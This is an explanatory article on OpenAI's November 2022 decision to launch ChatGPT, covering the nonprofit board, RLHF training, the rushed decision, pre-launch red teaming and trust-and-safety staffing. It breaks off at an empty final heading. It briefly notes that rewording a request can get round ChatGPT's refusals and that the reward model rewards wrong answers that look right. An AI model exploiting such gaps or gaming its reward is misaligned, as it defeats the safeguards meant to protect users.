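# How OpenAI decided to launch ChatGPT in November 2022

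## What was OpenAI in 2022, and what did it release on 30 November?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies in ordinary language to what a person types. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. The company had decided to launch it about two weeks earlier, and former directors say that nobody told the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. How serious that is depends partly on the board's role, and partly on whether OpenAI released a new technology that day or a new way to use one it already sold.

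### The nonprofit and the company beneath it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It told the US tax authority that it did not plan "any role in developing commercial products or equipment", according to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. By 2019 its leaders wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it set up OpenAI LP, which OpenAI (2019) described as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but their returns were capped. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Even then, OpenAI said it was concentrating on new technologies, not commercial products. By 2022 it was selling access to its language models through an API, a programming interface that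 let developers build the models into their own software.

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners contribute money or work and share the returns. The limited partners were investors and employees. The general partner was a small company controlled by the nonprofit, OpenAI Inc., so the nonprofit's directors had ultimate control of the partnership. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the form that American charities file each year, describes the nonprofit as "the governing body for all of OpenAI", overseeing all the company's activities through its board.

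On paper, this gave the nonprofit complete control, but it reported only two employees and about $1.3 million of spending for the year. The researchers, engineers and products were all in the company, and the directors had almost no staff of their own. The nonprofit also had no written whistleblower policy yet. OpenAI said in the return that one would come with a later governance update.

OpenAI had also written rules against divided loyalty. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the company at one time, and only directors without a stake could vote where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. The one example that OpenAI gave of such a vote was a decision about payouts, which leaves it unclear whether a product launch would ever have counted. (In 2022 four of the eleven people named in the tax return took part in an equity scheme at the company. OpenAI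 did not say which four, but even if all of them were directors they would have been a minority.)

OpenAI set out the purpose of all this control in its charter, a short statement of principles. There it describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Critics and defenders of the board have long quoted one sentence from the charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interest, and the directors of an ordinary company owe theirs to the company and its shareholders. The sentence was on OpenAI's website on 7 November 2022, three weeks before the launch.

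OpenAI also promised in the charter to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise AGI's broad benefit, and to do the research needed to make AGI safe. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

The charter does not contain the word "director" or any rule about who must approve a release or be told about one. Directors were answerable for its principles because the company's paperwork put the charter ahead of profit and the board controlled the company. They had the power to enforce those principles because a majority could add or remove board members and, as the November 2023 article *Non-profit motives* put it, the board answered only to itself. But most of the charter's specific promises concern AGI,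 and OpenAI did not present ChatGPT as AGI, so directors had to use their own judgement about what their duty to humanity required when the company released a chatbot.

Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor. It pledged $1 billion in 2019 and provided its Azure cloud computing, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. In return it got commercial terms and licences to OpenAI's technology. The general partner kept control, and Microsoft had no seat of its own on the nonprofit board, although one director, Reid Hoffman, also sat on Microsoft's board. According to a description of the structure that OpenAI published in 2023, and that VentureBeat quoted, the licences covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's directors would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. That description is later than the launch, so it is good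 but not conclusive evidence of the terms in November 2022.

OpenAI changed this arrangement in October 2025, when it completed a recapitalization. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, remains in control and holds shares that Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued at about $130 billion.

### Who sat on the board

The nonprofit had nine directors when ChatGPT came out, of whom three were OpenAI executives and six were not employees. The hours below are the weekly averages OpenAI declared for 2022, first for the nonprofit and then for its related companies.

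| Director | Position | OpenAI executive? | Hours a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Yes | 5 + 35 |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Yes | 5 + 35 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | 5 + 35 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | 3 + 0 |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn | No | 3 + 0 |
| Will Hurd | Former US congressman | No | 3 + 0 |
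| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | 3 + 3 |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | No | 3 + 0 |
| Shivon Zilis | Executive at Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company | No | 3 + 0 |

Non-employee directors outnumbered employee directors six to three. Most of them spent about three hours a week on board work, according to a tax form, though such figures are rough.

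There is solid evidence that OpenAI had nine directors in November 2022: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner, Hoffman, Hurd and Zilis. Many press accounts list only the first six, who made up the board that dismissed Altman in November 2023, after the other three had left. OpenAI reported nine voting directors at the end of 2022 and named nine. All nine also appear among the directors for 2021 in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's filings. The only other name for 2021 is Holden Karnofsky, whom Toner seems to have replaced that autumn. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, found no changes during 2022. The newest members were therefore Toner and Hurd, whose appointment OpenAI (2021) had announced in May 2021, and both had been directors for a year or more when ChatGPT appeared.

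### GPT-3.5 and how OpenAI trained it

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The first version used a model from the GPT-3.5 family, which succeeded 2020's GPT-3. That model finished training in early 2022, months before anyone set a launch date.

Predicting text is not the same as being useful. A model that has learned only to continue web pages may meet a question with three more questions, because a web page might well do that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the remedy that OpenAI used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They applied it to GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. It has three steps:

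1. People write answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good replies to sample requests. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, on about 13,000 requests.
2. People rank answers. The model produced several replies to the same request, and the contractors put them in order from best to worst. From these rankings, on some 33,000 requests, the researchers trained a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a single number predicting how much the contractors would like it.
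3. The language model trains against the reward model. It wrote replies to another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model so that high-scoring replies became more likely. Nobody had to rate these replies by hand.

Contractors preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the full GPT-3. On tasks where answers were supposed to draw only on a text supplied with the request, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the request asked for respectful language, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. It still made up facts and could miss a false premise in a question.

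Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a model trained this way learns the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly the contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general. The reward model also does not check facts, so a wrong answer earns a high score if it looks right to the people ranking the answers.

### What ChatGPT added

In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", trained by the same methods with small differences in the data. The main difference was the addition of dialogue in which trainers played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had recast as dialogue. For the ranking step, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model generate alternatives, and asked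 the trainers to rank them. This training let ChatGPT handle follow-up questions, whereas an earlier model treated each request more or less on its own.

OpenAI's developer customers already had access to similar models. They could type requests to InstructGPT on a test page, the Playground, though chat made up only 8.4% of the requests that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use. A new GPT-3.5 model for developers, davinci-003, also used RLHF, as VentureBeat reported on the day ChatGPT appeared. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had recently presented Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback. Unlike ChatGPT, Sparrow could look things up on the internet.

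The technical step was modest. OpenAI added training for conversation and a free, plain web page with a box to type in. Its staff described the release in similar terms in early 2023 interviews reported in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, described a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and Liam Fedus, a scientist there, said that the team had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". They were speaking after the launch, but the launch post supports their account. The change in access was much larger, since people who had never written code could now use a model of this kind without paying.

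### The launch post and the tweets

The post was frank about faults. OpenAI listed five:

- ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".
- Small changes in wording could turn a refusal into a correct answer.
- It was wordy and overused certain phrases.
- It guessed at the meaning of an ambiguous question when it should have asked.
- It would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, despite OpenAI's efforts to make it refuse.

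Several of these problems came from the training. OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. The model was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers, which looked more thorough. OpenAI also guarded against harmful requests with an automatic filter that warned about or blocked some kinds of unsafe content, though it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content.

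Altman announced the launch on Twitter the same day. He called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But he expected such models to change how people use computers every day, and wrote that "until we get neural interfaces, language interfaces are probably the next best thing".

OpenAI called the release a "research preview". The launch post doesn't formally define the term, but OpenAI's usage makes it fairly clear that the public could try an unfinished system, free during the preview, so that the company could get feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. Users could report bad answers on the page itself, and a contest offered up to $500 in API credits for feedback. The phrase "low-key research preview" became a running joke inside the company, and employees printed it on laptop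 stickers, according to a press account that Willison (2023) reposted.

The policy behind the label was "iterative deployment", which meant releasing systems in stages so that what OpenAI learned from one release would shape the safeguards on the next. In the post, OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest such step, with safeguards informed by lessons from GPT-3 and from Codex, its model for writing computer code. It said it would carry the lessons of ChatGPT into "the deployment of more capable systems". In the 2022 tax return, OpenAI used the same term for ChatGPT and described the image generator DALL·E 2, also from 2022, as "deployed iteratively". The policy is based on the idea that public use provides safety knowledge that a laboratory cannot get alone. It also means that some faults are discovered only after the public has encountered them. In the post, OpenAI gave no end date for the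 preview and did not say what findings would lead it to withdraw the chatbot.

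## Why did OpenAI launch in November, and who decided?

OpenAI decided in mid-November 2022 to launch ChatGPT at the end of the month. Altman probably made the final decision, and the best explanation for the hurry is a rumour that a rival was working on a chatbot. But insiders' accounts of the decision differ considerably, most were given a year or more later, and no written record of it seems to be public. OpenAI had spent much of the year building a chatbot and then put it aside that autumn, so the decision to launch was a change of mind.

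### How the work on chat began

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a December 2021 program that could search the internet and write answers to questions. Four OpenAI employees recalled its origins two years after the launch in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*. The team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and began connecting a similar one to GPT-3.5. They first called the result "Chat with GPT-3.5". Nick Turley, the head of product, remembers the change to "ChatGPT" as a split-second decision.

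Kahn (2023) also describes a research purpose in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, which Fortune published eight weeks after the launch. OpenAI's staff found it hard to get GPT-3 to produce exactly what a user wanted. One team thought that reinforcement learning would help and that a chatbot would be a good place to try it, because people talking to a program give it constant feedback on how well it is doing. The team started building in early 2022. So the chat interface began as a way to improve language models, which may be why OpenAI spent so much of that year unsure who the chatbot was for.

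More than one group at OpenAI was working towards an assistant. Reuters reported in June 2026 (republished by Inside Retail) that some employees were building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, was working separately on a chat interface. Reuters cited four people familiar with the matter, and Schulman did not respond to its request for comment. The Verge describes only one team, perhaps because both efforts ended up in the same product.

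Nobody outside OpenAI seemed to be waiting for ChatGPT. The company had shown a chatbot earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and hardly anyone noticed. Machine-learning researchers considered chatbots a backwater, and the ChatGPT team could not think of one that had succeeded.

### The trial with friends and relatives

The team tested its prototype on about 50 friends and relatives. Turley emailed each of them every day to check in. Many did not seem to use it much. Fedus could not give The Verge exact figures, but he remembered about 10% of the group, or roughly five people, using it daily. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, remembered two company founders who talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

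The team later saw these numbers as a sign of staying power, but they are weak evidence either way. The group was tiny, the testers knew people who had built the chatbot, and the daily email from the head of product could have prompted them to open the app. The trial settled nothing, because doubters could point to the 45 people who did not use the chatbot every day and supporters could point to the two founders.

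Brockman told Kahn in January 2023 that beta testers had not embraced the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. It is unclear whether he meant the same 50 people. Two months later, at SXSW, he described months of internal and beta testing, according to IoT World Today's *The Story Behind ChatGPT* (2023). The aim was to avoid a public embarrassment like Tay, a racist chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn soon after release.

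Staff were not very impressed either. "None of us were that enamored by it," Brockman told Forbes, according to Nolan's February 2023 article, *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'*.

### Shelving the chatbot and reviving it

In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's leaders shelved the chatbot. The best source is a passage from a February 2023 Forbes article, quoted by Willison, which reports that "Altman and company" decided to concentrate on tools for particular fields instead. Kahn, citing Brockman, similarly reported that OpenAI switched to building expert chatbots for professionals, and that the effort ran into trouble partly because the company lacked the right data to train them.

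That problem follows fairly directly from how OpenAI relies on people to write and rank answers. Contractors can do this for everyday requests, but experts would presumably have to do it for an expert chatbot.

According to Forbes, OpenAI reversed course in November after the specialised tools had failed to catch on inside the company. Forbes also cited the excitement about Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Brockman described the reversal to Kahn as almost a "Hail Mary", a long, desperate pass at the end of an American football game. He admitted that he had been among those who did not know whether it would work.

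Fedus and Kim gave The Verge a milder account in 2024. They recalled a debate about whether to launch something narrower, such as a tool for meetings, writing or coding, and said Schulman opposed this because he wanted to keep the focus broad. They did not mention any shelving. Brockman is the better witness on the shelving because he was OpenAI's president and spoke within about three months of the launch. Both versions could be true if Schulman and his colleagues kept working on the general chatbot while the company focused on other things. Kim's recollection that much of the system already existed by mid-November fits this explanation.

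### Whether to wait for GPT-4

Once a general chatbot was back in favour, OpenAI still had to choose when to release it and on which model. GPT-4 was already in development, with features such as web browsing and running computer code, so it made sense to wait and build ChatGPT on the better model. Reuters's four sources said that officials had at one point considered launching the chat-based assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. This was the alternative to a November launch, though the sources did not describe it as a settled plan.

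OpenAI had several reasons to wait. Kim and Fedus recalled that some colleagues wanted a more polished product, especially after seeing other companies' half-finished bots fail. Facebook had just taken down one of these, Galactica, after it generated false research. GPT-3.5 also made things up, and Fedus said that ChatGPT at the time "couldn't even do arithmetic". The end of November was also a bad time for a small team to launch, with the winter holidays coming. Turley has said that he certainly wouldn't have wanted to ship then if he had known how big the launch would be.

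OpenAI's executives were also unsure about the more basic question of whether to release a chatbot at all. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described their debate in an interview for CNBC's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch* (2023). According to the extract in OODA Loop, the executive team spent an entire meeting on the question weeks before the launch. Lightcap thought this unusual, since Altman likes to move through topics quickly. OpenAI had a limited number of GPUs, the chips that run its models, and it mostly thought of itself as a company that made tools for developers and businesses. A free chatbot for the public would use those chips on people who were not its customers. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about communicating with the models in text.

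The date of that meeting would help explain the decision. If it took place before the middle of November, Altman wanted to launch before he heard the rumour about Anthropic, which only added urgency. If it took place later, it may have been part of the reaction to the rumour. "Weeks before" fits either date, though two weeks is rather short for that phrase.

But OpenAI seemed to have little to lose by trying. The model had existed since early in the year, and hardly anyone at the company expected a large audience. Schulman and Altman believed it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly. Their view also fit OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, since a November launch would give people some months to get used to a weaker chatbot before GPT-4 arrived.

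### Two weeks in November

Rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached OpenAI in mid-November. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former vice president of research, had set up the AI company with several colleagues after leaving OpenAI in late 2020. In the Reuters story, which also appeared as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), four people familiar with the matter said that Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. One of them recalled a sudden change: "we got to ship this in two weeks".

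According to Kim, most of the system already existed, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses, so the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks on red teaming. Reuters reports less precisely that Altman told staff to "develop" a chatbot, which could suggest that OpenAI built ChatGPT in those two weeks.

The timing of the decision is the best-established part of the story. The Verge places the final decision two weeks before the end of November, and Reuters's sources also remembered a two-week rush. In December 2023, The New York Times reported that OpenAI launched ChatGPT two weeks after Altman approved it, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). These accounts suggest a date around 16 November.

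### Who made the decision

Altman has said that he made the decision to launch. He told Bloomberg, in an interview published in January 2025, that staff had asked why he was making them launch and told him, "It's not ready." He said that he made few decisions by simply announcing what OpenAI would do, but that "this was one of them", as quoted by Keegan (2025), in *Altman*. Josh Tyrangiel, the interviewer, retold the story in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Future Under Sam Altman — And Donald Trump*, writing that people inside OpenAI basically thought the chatbot would fail, while Altman thought it was more than good enough.

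Only weeks earlier, Fedus and Kim, who worked on the launch, had instead told The Verge that Schulman had the deciding vote and that he pushed for an early release alongside Altman. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao attributes the decision to OpenAI's executives and describes them as reacting to the rumour about Anthropic.

The accounts vary a good deal in how close they are to the events:

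| Account | Time after launch | Who supplied it | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kahn | 8 weeks | Brockman | "OpenAI", with no person named |
| Forbes, quoted by Willison | 2–3 months | Forbes, which interviewed Brockman | "OpenAI", after Altman and others had shelved the chatbot |
| OODA Loop | 1 year | Lightcap | Executives debated it, with Altman in favour |
| Business Insider | 1 year | The New York Times | Altman approved it |
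| The Verge | 2 years | Fedus and Kim | Schulman, with Altman also in favour |
| Keegan | 2 years | Altman | Altman, against his staff's advice |
| Hao's *Empire of AI* | 2–3 years | Hao's reporting | Executives |
| Inside Retail | 3½ years | Four unnamed people, through Reuters | Altman |

The two earliest accounts do not name anyone who made the final decision. People started to name Altman or Schulman only after ChatGPT had become one of the most successful software products ever, by which time there was good reason to want credit for launching it.

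Much of the disagreement probably arose because people saw different parts of the decision. Fedus and Kim were on the team, so they would have seen Schulman settle the argument within it. Executives and their staff would have seen Altman commit the company's chips and people. A version that fits most of the evidence is that Altman decided OpenAI would launch a chatbot before the end of the month, and Schulman persuaded the team that the general chatbot on GPT-3.5 was good enough to be that product. This is a reconstruction, and no source describes exactly this division of labour.

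The Verge reports that Schulman "made the final call", while Reuters reports that Altman gave an order. If Altman had already ordered the launch, the final decision was not Schulman's. Altman more likely decided, because as chief executive he could overrule Schulman, and there is no sign that Schulman could overrule him. Reuters's sources, the New York Times report and Altman himself also name Altman. An article for ChatGPT's third anniversary, excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, also says that Altman pressed ahead while some employees worried that the company was rushing out an unfinished product.

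The case for Schulman is still stronger than the number of sources suggests. Altman had an obvious interest in remembering that he had been right when his staff were wrong. Fedus and Kim had no such interest in crediting Schulman, since they spoke to The Verge as OpenAI employees after he had left for Anthropic.

According to Keegan's article, Altman told his staff that OpenAI did not appreciate what it had. The remark is poor evidence that he knew in mid-November what ChatGPT would become. Keegan reports it directly after the story of the launch decision, which makes it read like a prediction, but Tyrangiel places a very similar remark about a week after the launch, when Altman could already see usage climbing from day to day.

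The team was divided over when to release ChatGPT, so Altman did not overrule a united staff. Schulman was firmly for an early release, others wanted to wait, and Brockman was unsure. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, oversaw ChatGPT's development and release, according to the venture capital firm a16z. She presumably took part in the executives' debate, but her position is unclear.

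### The reasons for launching

OpenAI said publicly that it launched ChatGPT to get feedback, and staff repeated this in the early 2023 interviews that vaxxfacts reposted from MIT Technology Review. This fits well with the plan Turley remembers, which was to release the chatbot, go home for the holidays, and come back to learn what people wanted from an AI assistant. It was reasonable to want to learn this, since a trial with 50 friends had settled so little.

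Altman and Schulman also wanted people to have access to AI soon. Altman's reasons were partly about safety. He told Bloomberg, in a passage Keegan quotes, that the risks of misuse were real but that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". He said this in 2025 about ChatGPT's risks in general, so it is better evidence of his outlook than of what he argued in November 2022.

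Both of these are reasons to release a chatbot early, but they do not explain why OpenAI went from thinking about March to launching within two weeks. Waiting until January would have given its staff a holiday, and OpenAI could have collected feedback just as well then.

Competition is the best-supported explanation for the November date. Besides Reuters and Hao, The Verge mentions a New York Times report that some team members worried competitors would get to market first with a new wave of bots. The anniversary article in Briefly says Altman wanted to beat a competitor and to see how ordinary people would use the technology. These sources may not be fully independent, because reporters who cover OpenAI often talk to the same former employees.

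On 1 October 2022, two months before the launch, Altman emailed OpenAI's board about a plan to release a language model roughly as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware. "We'd like to do it soon, before Stability or someone else does," he wrote. (Stability is the company behind Stable Diffusion.) He expected the release to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new efforts to get funding. The email became public through the Musk v. Altman case, and Willison has quoted it.

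The passage that Willison quotes concerns a different model and does not mention ChatGPT or Anthropic. But it shows Altman considering a release that autumn by asking who else might release one first, with the same wave of new tools in mind that Forbes later connected with the November reversal. This makes the reports about Anthropic more believable, because he was reasoning this way before ChatGPT was a success and before anyone had a story to tell about it.

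The rumour was only half right. Anthropic had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in early 2022, but had held it back to do safety research. According to Hao, Anthropic was not planning an imminent release in November. Claude came out a few months after ChatGPT. So OpenAI probably hurried to beat a launch that Anthropic had not scheduled.

The rivalry was also personal, which may have made the rumour harder to ignore. Many OpenAI employees had seen the departure of Amodei and his colleagues, who promised to put safety first, as a rebuke to Altman. Hao also cites morale as a motive, saying executives worried about how staff would react if Anthropic released a chatbot first. That worry is plausible, but it depends on the same rumour, so it does not separately explain the date.

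Altman's account, as Keegan and Tyrangiel report it, does not mention competitors. In it, he made a judgement about the product and was right. This is compatible with everything Reuters reported, since someone who already wanted to "just try it" would have needed less persuading when the rumour arrived. The accounts conflict only if Altman means that competition played no part, and he does not seem to have said that.

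Kahn suggested that money may have been another motive. OpenAI was raising a large round of funding when it launched ChatGPT, though it said the timing was a coincidence. The following January, it announced a new investment from Microsoft of up to $10 billion. Fortune had seen documents projecting revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million, not counting employee stock options.

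A company's denial is weak evidence on a question like this. A stronger reason to doubt that OpenAI timed the launch to impress investors is that its staff mostly expected few people to notice. Brockman and Lightcap both described colleagues who doubted that the chatbot was worth the effort. Fundraising may have made executives more willing to take a chance, but there is no direct evidence that it set the date.

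### The written record

No memo, minutes or message approving the launch seems to be public, though some may well exist. An executive meeting devoted to a single question could have left notes or an agenda. According to the article in Briefly, somebody also told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, and people often send such instructions in writing.

A New York Times article published on 5 December 2023, which New Savanna (2023) quotes, drew on corporate documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers across the industry. If the report that Altman approved the launch comes from the same research, it could be based on a document or only on somebody's memory.

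The other place to look is the Musk case, which has already produced the October email. Anything Altman or Brockman told the court about November would be stronger evidence than their interviews, because they would have said it under oath.

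## What safety checks came first, and which staff were consulted?

OpenAI spent much of the two weeks before the launch having people try to make ChatGPT misbehave. It compared the results with those of its older models, so ChatGPT only had to be no worse than what the company already offered. Jan Leike, who led the alignment team, and Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, knew about the tests and have defended the decision to go ahead. But some safety staff apparently did not notice the launch, and the team that dealt with abusive users was small and new.

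### Two weeks of red teaming

Kim recalled that in mid-November the chatbot had yet to be red-teamed, which means searching for wording that gets it to do something it should refuse. People had been beta-testing it for months, but beta testers mostly use a chatbot as its makers intend.

Leike gave the fullest description of the testing to Heaven in early 2023. Everybody at OpenAI "sat down and tried to break the model", he said, and outside groups did the same. "Trusted users" in an early-access programme also sent feedback. He did not name the outside groups or say how many people took part. There seems to be no public list of the harms the testers looked for. Staff have mentioned false answers, unsafe replies and ways round refusals, but it is unclear whether anyone tested for particular dangers, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud.

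The testers found faults. Agarwal said ChatGPT produced some unwanted outputs, but GPT-3.5 produced all of them too. Schulman was most concerned that the model made things up. He said OpenAI confirmed before the launch that ChatGPT seemed "a bit more factual and safe than other models", according to its "limited evaluations".

OpenAI did not publish those evaluations with the launch. In its launch post, it credited human feedback with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but gave an example instead of figures. When asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015, ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, while InstructGPT wrote that he had been very excited to come. ChatGPT's answer is a real improvement, but one example chosen by the company is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT got things right.

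OpenAI also had more testers than the 50 friends and relatives whom Turley emailed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman recalled that the company paid about 200 people to use the chatbot before release. He mentioned having to pay them as a sign of weak demand. He did not say that they were looking for dangerous behaviour, so they should not count as red teamers. If there were several groups of testers, that could explain why Schulman remembered beta testers with positive impressions and Brockman remembered unenthusiastic ones.

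A safety engineer judged OpenAI's testing more harshly, telling Karen Hao that a basic calculator gets more scrutiny than OpenAI's safety measures. The remark appears in Intelligibberish's *90 OpenAI Employees Told Her the Truth. Here's What They Said* (2026), a blog summary of Hao's reporting. The engineer is anonymous and may have been describing a different release, so the remark is weak evidence about November 2022.

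### Safety work inherited from earlier models

According to Heaven, the team did nothing different when it prepared ChatGPT for release, because it thought the standard for earlier models was high enough. This seems to conflict with Leike's statement in the same article that OpenAI did "additional" red teaming. OpenAI probably did more testing than before but kept the same standard for passing.

Schulman said that because InstructGPT and other language models were already available, ChatGPT was "good to go" as long as it was better than they were on factuality and other safety issues. Agarwal said the team did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already in use and "we know that it's already safe enough".

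Much of the protection came from training. The people who ranked ChatGPT's replies had a list of criteria, including truthfulness. Leike said OpenAI also wanted the chatbot to avoid toxic language, make clear that it was an AI and refuse requests for things it was not supposed to do. Agarwal said the model "just automatically learned refusal behavior" from the raters' preferences. It also picked up its stock phrase, about being a language model trained by OpenAI, because raters ranked such replies highly.

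A model trained this way tends to refuse requests that resemble those it learned to refuse, but someone who words a request differently may get an answer.

The automatic filter for unsafe content gave ChatGPT some additional protection. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes how, before the chatbot's release, outsourced workers in Kenya labelled examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse for OpenAI so that a program could learn to recognise similar text. According to Intelligibberish, one contractor, Mophat Okinyi, spent months reading descriptions of child abuse, which wrecked his mental health.

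OpenAI had a reasonable argument for judging ChatGPT against its older models. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year, and Schulman said that ChatGPT scored about the same as they did on standard benchmarks. Adding a chat page does not give a model the ability to write malware. If developers had used much the same model for months without disaster, the extra risk from adding another way to use it could look small.

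The weakness in this argument is that risk also depends on who uses a model and how many people use it. A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations might never affect a few developers, but would appear constantly on a popular website. Developers also tend to know that language models invent things, while many other people had never used one. Agarwal partly conceded the point in March 2023, when she said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known issues "really bubble up and become critical".

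Her confidence before the launch was conditional. She said the risk "felt fine" for a research preview, which is what OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be. The case for releasing it therefore depended partly on the release staying small, which was a guess about demand that red teaming could not have confirmed.

### Who knew about the launch

The Atlantic reported in November 2023, in a passage that Willison quotes, that many employees who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that ChatGPT had gone live. Hao and Charlie Warzel based the article on interviews with ten current and former employees, as Hao discussed in Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*.

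This seems unlikely if everybody at OpenAI had just spent time trying to break the model. Leike may have meant only that everybody was invited to try. People may also have tried the chatbot in November without knowing when, or whether, it would be released to the public. OpenAI had told staff not to describe the release as a product launch, and that instruction would have made the release easier to miss.

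Leike is the better source on the testing because he took part and spoke about three months later, though he was also an OpenAI manager describing his own company's precautions. The Atlantic's sources spoke a year after the launch, and its article came out just after the board dismissed Altman, when emotions inside the company were high. Its ten interviews cannot establish how many employees it meant by "many". Both accounts are still believable, and together they suggest that OpenAI consulted individual safety staff but did not formally consult the safety teams.

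The launch post gives some support to this. It ends by thanking nearly 90 people, including Leike and Agarwal, so alignment and policy staff clearly contributed. The list omits Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, but that proves little because it also omits Altman, Murati and Sutskever.

Nobody has described a formal sign-off in which a safety team had to approve the release. Murati, who oversaw the launch, also led OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, according to O'Brien (2023), who interviewed her for the Associated Press some months later. If she had the same duties in November 2022, she was responsible both for releasing the chatbot and for making sure it was safe. An employee who wanted to stop the launch on safety grounds would have had to persuade her or Altman, the launch's strongest supporter.

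There is no good evidence that anyone tried to slow the launch. The Atlantic reports that safety teams "pushed to slow things down" while product staff wanted to "build on the momentum", but ChatGPT had no momentum until it became popular, so this must refer to the months after the launch. The employees who were nervous beforehand seem to have worried mostly that the product was unfinished, and their jobs are not known.

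### The trust and safety team

Alignment researchers try to make a model behave well, while a trust and safety team writes the rules for users, looks for abuse and decides whom to ban. The trust and safety team's work mattered much more once anyone with an email address could open an account.

Willner joined Facebook's first team of moderators, wrote the company's first systematic content policies and later built a policy team at Airbnb, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Dave Willner*. He left Airbnb in 2021 and started at OpenAI as a consultant before becoming its first head of trust and safety. He stepped down in July 2023 after a year and a half in the post, according to The Decoder's *As AI safety concerns mount, OpenAI's trust and safety head steps down*. That puts his appointment around the beginning of 2022, less than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

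The only figure for the team's size is "barely a dozen" people when ChatGPT went viral. It comes from Intelligibberish, a second-hand source, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, each team member was responsible for more than 80,000 users when ChatGPT reached a million, five days after launch.

No team could read that many conversations, so most moderation had to be automated. Todor Markov, a researcher at OpenAI, built content moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4, according to the Integrity Institute's *GPT4*, though it is unclear which of them were ready in November. ChatGPT could refuse a bad request, but The Atlantic reports that safety teams struggled to build an automated way to ban people who repeatedly abused it.

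The clearest gap in the preparations was in planning how to police a large number of users. Staff have said very little about this, and most of the preparations they have described dealt with what the model would say. The team was probably adequate for the launch that OpenAI expected. It is not known whether anyone asked Willner if he was ready for a bigger launch.

### Doubts the night before

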